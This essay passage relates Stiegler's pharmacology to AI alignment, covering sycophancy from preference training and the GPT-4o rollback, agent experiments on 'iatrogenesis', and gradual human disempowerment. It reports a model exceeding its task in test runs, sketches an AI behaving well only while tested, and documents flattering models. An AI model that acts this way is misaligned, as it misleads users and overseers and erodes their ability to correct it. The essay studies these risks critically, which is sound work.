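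That test is too crude to define alignment, and the experiment with feeds on X suggests that a month may be too short. But it measures something that a count of accepted suggestions leaves out. Alignment researchers could use it without accepting any of Stiegler's other claims.

### An organ that works against its user

The alignment community has an equally serious objection to Stiegler. He described how techniques such as alphabetic writing harm people who rely on them, but he had no account of a technique that pursues a goal against its users or tries to stop them from giving it up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

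His remedies also depend on learning from experience. An endoscopist can learn how polyp software affects her by working with it and then without it, because the software behaves the same way in a trial as it does elsewhere. A system that can tell when people are testing it might behave well in the trial and differently afterwards. People would trust it more the longer they watched it behave well, so experience could make them less safe. People had centuries to correct their mistakes with writing, but they could not correct anything after a real loss of control.

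Stiegler's defenders could reply in part with his claim that external organs, like bodily organs, can harm people. In an autoimmune disease, for example, the cells that normally protect a person attack healthy tissue. This comparison covers harm from within but not strategic behavior, because an immune cell does not anticipate what a doctor will do next and hide from her.

His remarks on institutions come closer. In Shanghai, Stiegler described social groups as *complex exorganisms*, large organisms that are made up of people and their tools and outlast their individual members. A tobacco company is an example, though he did not give it. It can pursue growth at the expense of its customers, hide what it knows from regulators and resist attempts to restrain it, even if many of its employees would prefer otherwise. Stiegler thought that politics is the struggle against the tendency of such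 bodies to become destructive.

This supplies the missing idea of an artifact that works against the people it depends on, and it suggests treating powerful AI agents somewhat like companies. Law and public pressure restrain companies partly because they must act through people, who can refuse orders or leak documents to journalists. An AI agent made of many copies of one model might have no such people, so anyone extending Stiegler's account to agents would have to find another way to restrain them.

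Stiegler also left room for technical safeguards. He said in the same lecture that thought struggles against the harmful effects of exosomatization, but always by producing more exosomatization. A program that monitors an AI agent is an example, as is an off switch. Pharmacology therefore gives no reason to dismiss alignment research as a mere technical fix, but it does give a reason to ask how the safeguards affect the people who rely on them.

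That question matters for loss of control because the argument compares a system's abilities with those of its overseers. Alignment researchers mostly study how fast the systems improve, but the gap also widens if the overseers get worse, which may be happening. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic whose complaints Mowshowitz summarises, says that Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Anthropic also included a review by Claude in its assessment of the risks from its own models. Such a review may well catch errors that people missed, but staff who come to depend on Claude could lose the ability to notice when it is wrong.

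Companies could measure this by planting known errors in a model's code or its safety reports and recording what share the staff catch with AI help and what share without. The share caught without help is an estimate of q, the manager's chance of being right. If it fell from year to year, the company would be losing control of its systems even if they had stopped improving.

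## Training models to please: the GPT-4o rollback and the side effects of alignment methods

Alignment may itself be a pharmakon. Alignment researchers usually correct a model's behaviour by training it on people's judgements of its answers. This method helped turn programs that continue a text into assistants that answer questions. In April 2025 it also helped produce a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

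### How a small majority becomes a habit

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. After that, they typically train it on human preferences in three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the kinds of answers people chose.
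3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose a man asks whether he should leave his job to sell candles. One answer calculates that he would have to sell 400 candles a month to pay his rent, and another praises his courage. If 60 out of 100 people prefer the praise, the reward model learns to score it higher. Developers commonly assume that the share of people who prefer the first of two answers depends on their scores, r₁ and r₂:

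P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A share of 60% corresponds to a difference of about 0.41 between the scores.

Suppose also that the language model originally praised such plans 20% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 4. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the original model. Training that best balances the reward against this penalty multiplies the odds of praise by e^(0.41/β). If β is 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of about 58 and the model praises the plan about 94% of the time, so the 40 people who wanted the calculation will rarely get it.

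The method turns a modest majority among raters into near unanimity in the model's answers. This is useful when most people prefer the better answer, but it can also make the answers uniform and, if raters like praise, flattering.

### Five days in April

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company had noticed a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

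OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. It had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

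The update had passed its review. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial had correctly measured what users liked, so a larger one would only have measured it more precisely. The testers were judging whether users ought to get what they liked, the kind of question Stiegler assigned to reason. Like a judge who overrules a risk score, they had little to support their view except their own judgement.

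OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests. It promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when metrics looked good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let some users volunteer to try models early. Stiegler would probably have approved, since these changes interrupt an automatic process so that people can judge it. But the people judging still work for OpenAI. The company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* conceded that a single default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users, a problem that better testing does not solve.

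### How often models flatter

Agreement is often appropriate, so researchers have to distinguish it from flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with 3,298 messages from invented users and counted only cases where a model agreed with a claim it should have questioned. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models.

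When the researchers put a short profile of the user before the message, the rate rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined three collections of human preferences. In two of them, people chose the more agreeable of two answers about 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the candle example. But this preference was often strongest where the user was right. In the third collection, which sampled people in five countries to capture diverse values, the figure was only about 52%. Flattery therefore depends partly on whom developers ask for preferences and how they ask.

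Companies also use language models to compare answers, which can also introduce flattery. The researchers asked Claude Opus to write a grading guide for "supportiveness" without mentioning sycophancy, and the guide penalised answers that challenged the user's position. They then trained a small model separately on guides for 20 such values and compared each version with one trained on the opposite guide. Models trained on the original guides agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite guides. The difference was small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew during training.

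### What flattery does to people

The best evidence of harm comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that 11 models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of a set of Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

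In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who got one that did not flatter them, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they trusted their chatbot more and were keener to use it again. In a separate experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI did not reduce its effect.

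Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, the conversation moved people away from their initial leanings by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. It also made their answers more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further toward their initial leanings.

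These results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that did not flatter, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot. A flatterer who also mentions some facts can be worse than an honest adviser and better than no adviser. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, most of its benefit disappeared. People may also be easier to flatter about a quarrel than about an investment, because a quarrel involves more of their self-image.

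The two experiments also produced conflicting evidence about what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed the extra-sycophantic chatbot less and found it less useful. Perhaps people like some flattery but notice when there is too much, in which case the market would limit flattery without eliminating it.

### Time is a river

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examines the other side effect, uniformity. The researchers gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers from each model to every request. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers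 asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the problem. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look extraordinary. But two answers to the same request share a topic even when their ideas differ, so a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief are likely to score about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs of the models' answers did so two to three times as often, so some real uniformity remains.

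Nobody knows how this compares with people, who have described time as a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but did not use the responses because they suspected language models had written most of them.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) avoids the need for a human comparison by comparing models with their own earlier versions. The study followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training and tested it on 15 tasks. Two fully trained versions kept only 38% and 34% of the original model's diversity of meaning, although the vocabulary often became more varied.

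Some of this loss of diversity is welcome, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. The loss is harder to judge in stories, where a judging model chose the trained versions' work over the original's more than 97% of the time, but the number of effectively different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. On a set of questions about contested values, one trained version's answers lost 78% of their diversity.

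Preference training causes only part of this loss of diversity. The version that kept 38% had lost most of its diversity earlier, when it was trained to imitate answers from just two other models. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the problem further back, to the text models are first trained on. They fine-tuned a model on examples that included one metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, and it still most often wrote that time is a river. An implausible metaphor had to appear five to seven times in the examples before the model's usual metaphor changed. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly reveals and strengthens tendencies a model already has.

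Human raters can also strengthen these side effects. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favour conventional answers even when an unusual one is equally correct. A reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would therefore learn this bias.

Stiegler would have seen a threat to noodiversity, the variety of ways of thinking in a society. He worried that television gave millions of people the same memories, and some of the ideas a chatbot repeats do come from particular texts. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that researchers traced one model's habit of writing about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its training data. Whoever chose those stories influenced what the model's users would read, much as a broadcaster influences what viewers watch. But researchers have measured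 the diversity of what models write, which may not match the diversity of what people think, since people can read a dull metaphor without adopting it.

Adapting answers to each user is the obvious way to make them less uniform, but it may also increase flattery. Adding user profiles made all 14 models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study more sycophantic. Asking for originality seems safer. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, one measure of diversity more than tripled, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase.

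### When the treatment causes the illness

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, the forensic psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui (2026) makes the much stronger claim that the methods meant to make models safe produce disorders in groups of models. *Iatrogenesis* is harm caused by medical treatment. Ivan Illich, a critic of modern institutions, distinguished three kinds in 1976. A treatment can injure the patient, it can make people less able to look after themselves, and it can destroy a culture's own ways of coping with pain and death. The second kind is close to Stiegler's proletarianization.

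Fukui combines this with Foucault's account of pastoral power, in which an authority governs people by caring for them, so that they come to experience its rules as their own character. Fukui had seen something similar in treatment programmes for sex offenders, where some offenders learned to explain exactly why their actions were wrong. This satisfied their therapists, but these offenders remained as likely to reoffend.

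To test the idea in machines, Fukui put four AI agents in a simulated residence for seven days and had them discuss increasingly uncomfortable subjects. At each turn, an agent could speak to the group, whisper to one other agent or write a private monologue. Fukui ran the simulation 262 times, in Japanese and English.

Fukui varied censorship in 141 of them. Sometimes a filter blocked one agent's remarks about sex openly, and sometimes secretly. Fukui measured the outcome with a "collective pathology" score, which rose with private monologues and sexual words and fell with protective words, such as those about rights or safety. Secret censorship produced higher scores than open censorship in seven of eight combinations of model and language.

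The other 121 runs all used Llama 3.3, with either no safety instructions, Meta's standard ones, or the standard ones plus six principles and an order to check every answer against them. Fukui calculated a "dissociation" score for these runs, which rose with monologues and protective words and fell with sexual words. In every condition, the score was between 1.2 and 4.2 standard deviations higher under the heaviest instructions than under none. In an early sample of the heavily instructed agents, 67% of monologues expressed conflict just after the agent had publicly agreed with the group.

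The results also varied by language. Under secret censorship, Claude Sonnet scored high on collective pathology in Japanese but on dissociation in English. Fukui concludes that companies that test safety only in English will miss some of the effects, a sensible warning whatever one thinks of the theory. A companion paper, *Alignment Backfire* (2026), extends the work to 16 languages and removes the censorship to study alignment by itself.

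The experiments do not support the larger claim. Fukui changed the agents' instructions and never retrained a model, so the results provide little evidence about preference training. The dissociation score also counts protective words as a symptom. An agent told to follow safety principles will use more of these words and talk less about sex, so following its instructions will make it look more disordered. Fukui devised this score after seeing the pattern it describes, and acknowledges that others need to replicate the result with measures chosen in advance.

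The censorship result is also fragile. Seven out of eight comparisons would come out this way by chance about 3.5% of the time if they were independent, but the four models took part in the same conversations and influenced one another. For GPT-4o and Grok in Japanese, scores were higher with no censorship than with secret censorship. The uncensored groups were four copies of one model, while the other groups mixed different models, so this comparison is hard to interpret.

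Fukui also argues that iatrogenesis is built into alignment rather than accidental. This looks wrong for sycophancy, at least, since one model agreed inappropriately in fewer than one in 500 cases. Fukui wants developers to continue alignment work but monitor its side effects as rigorously as its benefits. Many alignment researchers would agree with this recommendation without accepting the theory.

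### Does measuring a side effect answer the objection?

Alignment researchers can reply that they discovered these problems themselves. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) credits Ethan Perez and colleagues with first documenting sycophancy on a large scale, in work published two years before the GPT-4o update. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues then traced it to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. On this view, flattery is an ordinary alignment failure, in which developers rewarded approval because they could measure it, and models learned to win approval instead of giving good advice. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) likewise treats the loss of diversity as a problem for AI safety.

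They can also point to progress. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 other models from eight companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that further training can raise or lower a model's diversity towards a chosen target.

Anyone who gives this reply concedes Stiegler's basic point. OpenAI wanted a helpful model, asked people what they found helpful, and harmed some of them by giving them more of it. This happened without anyone misusing GPT-4o or the model forming a secret plan. But those who reply this way treat the point as an engineering problem, which developers solve when the model's score improves.

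That depends on what the score measures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' rate does not count cases where a model wrongly contradicts someone, so a model that disagreed with everyone would get a perfect score. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that one benchmark ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic of a group of models and another ranked it the least. The first mainly measured agreement about facts, and the second how far models protect a person's self-image.

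Written principles often do not settle which value matters more, so someone has to decide. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on research showing that in a large share of preference data, the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer. If a grieving woman asks whether she could have saved her father, honesty and kindness may favour different replies. The rater chooses one, and the training data record the choice without the reason. Razeghi wants developers to keep a record of such reasons, as judges do in their written opinions, so that others can review them. Stiegler also wanted people to share and criticise such knowledge.

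A better score also does not improve users' ability to recognise flattery. Users' clicks helped to train the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI released it because users approved of it. As long as companies train and choose models by what users like, people's ability to recognise flattery will affect how much of it they get. If developers could remove flattery entirely by themselves, it would be an ordinary defect, and calling it a pharmakon would add little.

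## Gradual loss of human influence without a takeover

People could lose influence over their own societies because companies and governments no longer needed them, even if AI systems followed instructions perfectly and never flattered anyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their scenario, managers, ministers and customers each choose AI because it is cheaper or better, and together these choices leave people unable to steer their societies. No AI system has to outwit its overseers, as one would in a sudden loss of control. The idea reached a wide audience in October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, in which one researcher calls it "a civilization-scale problem".

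### Two earlier versions

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejected the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. He expected machine learning to make people much better at getting whatever they can measure. Reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, for example, so a system used to lower the police figures might discourage victims from reporting. In the first half of his story, such systems take over more decisions until human reasoning can no longer compete with them, and humanity goes "out with a whimper". In the second half, training also produces systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

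Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Mantas Mazeika included *enfeeblement* in a 2022 list of risks. People who delegate a growing number of important tasks to machines, they warned, may lose the ability to govern themselves, as in the film *WALL-E*, where robots look after passive humans on a spaceship. The center's summary, which Collins (2026) quotes in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, connects enfeeblement with mass unemployment. Enfeeblement is close to proletarianization because it concerns what people are still able to do, while Kulveit and colleagues are more interested in whether human abilities are still needed.

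### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to exercise it. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

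In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. A woman can buy a coffee because many people found it worthwhile to grow, ship and brew it, and because she earns money from her own work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, people may have no other work to move to. The damage can begin before a machine can do the job, since people stop training for occupations they expect to disappear.

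In the milder version of this future, people remain rich by today's standards while their share of economic power shrinks. In the harsher version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

Culture depends on people to hold and spread ideas, so an ideology that destroys its followers usually dies with them. This has limited how harmful ideologies can become. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas would weaken that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. People could then get another company's model to behave like Sydney with a few lines of instructions. In Stiegler's terms, Sydney is a tertiary retention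 that spread from one model to another, with people mostly publishing the texts that carried it.

The three systems also affect one another. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and friendlier laws and attitudes bring them more profit. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the drift could become irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that this requires people to lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. The second condition is harder to establish because people have often regained lost power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this happened in societies that still depended on people's labour.

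### A government that can do without its citizens

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that rulers' need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials pushed states to become more responsive to their people. Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens when AI removes that need.

Suppose a government raises 100 billion a year in taxes, 85 billion from people's wages and spending and 15 billion from the profits of AI companies. If strikes and emigration cut what people pay by a fifth, the government loses 17 billion and has to negotiate. Now suppose AI does most of the work and the proportions are reversed. The same protest costs the government 3 billion, and it can probably ignore it.

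Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government lives mainly off income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on its citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, compares a future of AI-driven unemployment with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where it says most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are better examples of the danger because their governments have given citizens subsidies and public jobs without giving them much say in how the country is run.

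Researchers also disagree about whether oil causes autocracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing resource income did not generally make them less democratic. So a change in who pays the taxes may not be enough to undo a working democracy.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government needs police officers and soldiers as well as taxes, and these people can refuse to fire on a crowd. With autonomous weapons and automated surveillance, a government would need fewer people who could refuse, and might stop a protest before it began.

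If AI systems also draft and interpret legislation, the law may become so intricate that citizens need an AI system to find out what they are allowed to do. Stiegler valued alphabetic writing partly because any citizen who could read could check a ruling against the text. Citizens would lose this check even if the government still published every law.

Kulveit and colleagues object that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, the obvious remedy for lost wages, shifts the burden onto the state. The government would gain leverage over people who no longer had economic leverage over it.

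### Stiegler on the end of employment

Stiegler had forecast the economic part of this a decade earlier in *Automatic Society*, where he predicted that automation would soon end wage labour as the normal way of earning a living. He relied partly on press reports, including one about a study by the consultants Roland Berger, who thought automation could destroy three million French jobs by 2025. Workers had used their wages to buy what industry produced, so he expected an economy without wages to run short of customers.

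The forecast of job losses was wrong about the date, which is a reason to distrust anyone who gives a year. In 2024 a larger share of working-age people in France had jobs than at any time since the national statistics office began measuring this in 1975. But that is weak evidence about the next decade, because the software of 2014 could not do most office work and current AI can do a good deal of it.

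Kulveit and colleagues agree with Stiegler that ordinary choices can add up to a disaster nobody intends, and that those who hold back lose out to competitors. They also note that culture shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. But they disagree with him about the value of paid employment. Stiegler distinguished *employment*, in which people carry out procedures for pay, from *work*, in which they exercise knowledge and add to it. He thought industry had already removed the knowledge from most employment, so the end of employment could free people to work, provided that society supported them in another way, such as the contributory income he proposed. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, even a dull job gives people leverage, because somebody needs them to keep doing it.

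Stiegler also distinguished desire, which attaches a person to something for years, from drives, which push a person to seek immediate satisfaction, and he thought marketing exploited drives at the expense of desire. *Memetic Capture* (2026) raises a similar worry about what people want, extending Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture. It argues that cultural disempowerment keeps people from noticing it, because they judge a change in their culture by preferences that the change has already altered. They feel that they have simply come to want something else, so they have no reason to boycott or vote against the change. This claim, like Stiegler's view of preferences, needs a test that doesn't rely on people's current preferences, such as having them spend a month without the AI system they use.

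### A driver in every cab

Suppose a city introduces trains that drive themselves, but the union's contract requires a driver in the cab of every train. After ten years, the older drivers have forgotten how to brake by hand and the younger ones never learned. They still have bargaining power, because they can stop the trains by staying at home.

In the second city, the company dismisses its drivers. They take over a disused line in the hills, restore some old trains, and teach anyone who wants to learn. They know more about trains than before, but if they went on strike, it would affect only tourists.

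Stiegler's account identifies the loss in the first city, and Kulveit and colleagues' account identifies the loss in the second. Either loss can lead to the other. When the contract in the first city expires, the drivers will struggle to explain why anyone should renew it. The drivers in the hills depend on money and track that other people control, and may not be able to keep teaching without them.

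The difference affects what researchers should measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. Such measures might detect what happened in the second city but would probably miss what happened in the first. To detect that, someone would have to switch off the automatic controls and see whether the drivers could stop a train.

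### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025, using Claude to classify them. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two were at Anthropic.

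They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for each. Examples include Claude confirming that the government is plotting against a user, a user trusting only Claude's ethical guidance, and a user letting Claude make many of her decisions.

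Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). A chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily.

Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. About 0.048% of all conversations showed signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues think the true figures are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

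Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". This gives some support to Alombert's worry about the condolence letter. But Sharma and colleagues write that "deskilling is not necessarily disempowering", and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Under their definition, a man who sends a love letter written by Claude is not disempowered if it expresses exactly what he feels. Alombert would still object that he had not practised writing one.

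The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. They could not determine why, but users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential, but less often than average to those with signs that the user had acted against her values. The first finding is a problem for companies that train models on such ratings. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering ones.

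These figures are rough. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so random guesses would come that close 62.5% of the time if all four were equally common. The researchers also treated each conversation separately, so they could not see whether anyone became more dependent over time.

The study provides even less evidence about whether employers and governments need people. Sharma and colleagues suggest one connection, that people who work with AI may outcompete those who don't while producing work that expresses their own values less well. The economy could then drift away from what people want while most of them still have jobs.

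### Everyone, or everyone else?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence in this way but doubts that everyone would. He argues that if people stop earning wages, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest for them. Their spending will also give them influence over culture. The leaders of the most powerful governments and AI companies are few enough to coordinate, and honest AI advisers would warn them if competition was about to ruin them all. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, despite well-aligned AI, is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

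Kulveit replied in the comments that people at the top may keep their titles but lose their power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much they collect or how it is spent. Similarly, Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge of it. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power so quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way peacefully because they knew what had happened to the others. This is a good objection to the example because it makes the history look more like a takeover than a gradual loss of power.

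Kulveit's reply about money is stronger. Shares have value only while a state enforces property rights, so people who lived off their investments would depend heavily on the state. Another defender of the paper added that people who lose their savings today can go back to work, but could not if nobody wanted their labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself cites the English landed aristocracy, who started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

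Wealth does not protect people from bad ideas. Kulveit pointed out that anonymous accounts run by people with almost no money can influence what American billionaires believe. Davidson answered that humans will own the AI systems that produce culture, and that a rich person with sufficiently harmful beliefs will tend to lose influence.

One of the paper's co-authors suggested that leaders might give up control knowingly. A ruler could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI system do as it pleased afterwards, and rivals would have to make similar bargains to keep up. Davidson thought this would be a problem only if the AI did not represent its owner's interests. He also tried to make the best case for the thesis, imagining about twenty competing AI companies whose customers prefer systems that play down bad news. He found this scenario more convincing than he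 had expected, but still less worrying than AI that seeks power.

Stiegler's concern with knowledge strengthens Kulveit's side of this dispute. Like Russell's off-switch proposal, Davidson's argument relies on people being able to recognise good advice. Honest AI would make up for what owners and leaders do not understand, but they would need an independent way to check whether their AI was honest.

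Davidson also asked whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned system might govern better. Collins takes this argument seriously. He has argued for giving more decisions to algorithms, because research since the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book on the subject has shown that statistical predictions can beat human judgement. But he fears that competition will drive people to hand over more and more decisions until no human is involved. One can accept both points by delegating decisions only where people could still take back control of them.

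### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks the scenario treats people as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make matters worse but none in which people notice what is happening and resist. People have often resisted in the past. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects skilled professionals who lose their jobs to AI to organise more effectively than those workers did, and thinks they could come into serious conflict with people whose living depends on AI. Europe, China and the United States also have such different institutions that AI is unlikely to have the same effect in all three.

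Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but mainly to say that AI surveillance could defeat it. They also argue that a country that protects its people's role may fall behind countries that do not, and they admit that their proposals, such as limits on what AI systems may own, would require international coordination. But none of this shows that coordination will fail, and Jedlička is right that they say too little about politics.

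The historical examples do not settle whether resistance would work. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. American screenwriters did better in 2023, when they won limits on how studios could use AI after striking for almost five months. But such a strike works only while the studios need writers, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict.

This counts against another of Davidson's suggestions, to deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerges, when people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. They may well understand it better by then, but they will have less power to do anything about it if employers and governments have already stopped needing them.

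## Stiegler's remedies in practice: Plaine Commune and Tournesol

Stiegler's remedy for the harms of digital technology combined an economy that rewards people for developing knowledge, an income to support them while they do so, and software for interpretation and debate.

From 2016, Stiegler tried to introduce this treatment in Plaine Commune, a group of nine towns just north of Paris. Tournesol, a website where people compare videos, began without him, but Alombert considers it an example of the kind of software he wanted.

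### Paying people to learn

Stiegler's *economy of contribution* starts from the claim that a place grows richer when its inhabitants practise and share knowledge. In the interview *Les Territoires apprenants contributifs*, published in the journal Visions solidaires pour demain, he took an example from the engineer Pierre Veltz. Dutch growers sold tulips on the Côte d'Azur that were cheaper and better than those grown in the south of France. Veltz thought they succeeded because gardeners, traders and ordinary families shared what they knew.

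Employers don't pay for most of this knowledge, such as knowing how to bring up a child. Stiegler therefore proposed a *contributory income*, modelled on unemployment insurance for French performing artists. Under that insurance, a musician who has worked 507 hours in twelve months can draw benefits between engagements. She can practise during those weeks, and her next concerts count towards renewing her benefits.

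Stiegler wanted to extend this arrangement to other kinds of work. His Institut de recherche et d'innovation, or IRI (2020), explains that people would receive the income while they developed knowledge in a workshop, provided they later used that knowledge in intermittent paid jobs. For example, a mother who had studied how screens affect babies might teach nursery staff for a few weeks a year and so renew her right to the income.

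This condition distinguishes the proposal from a basic income and is the hardest part to apply. A musician's payslips show how many hours she has worked, but there is no similar record of time spent learning to bring up a child. IRI admitted that it had no indicators of the economic effects of such knowledge. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about incomes paid out of taxes also applies here, since recipients would depend on the state, although the intermittent jobs would give them some leverage.

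The software would begin with groups. IRI's *Rapport d'activités 2025* (2026) contrasts this with Facebook, which treats the individual as the basic unit of a network. The alternative draws on work by Harry Halpin and Yuk Hui. Members of a group would annotate a film or text, and an algorithm would look for where their interpretations diverge and suggest a debate, instead of predicting what each person will click on next.

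### Ten years in Plaine Commune

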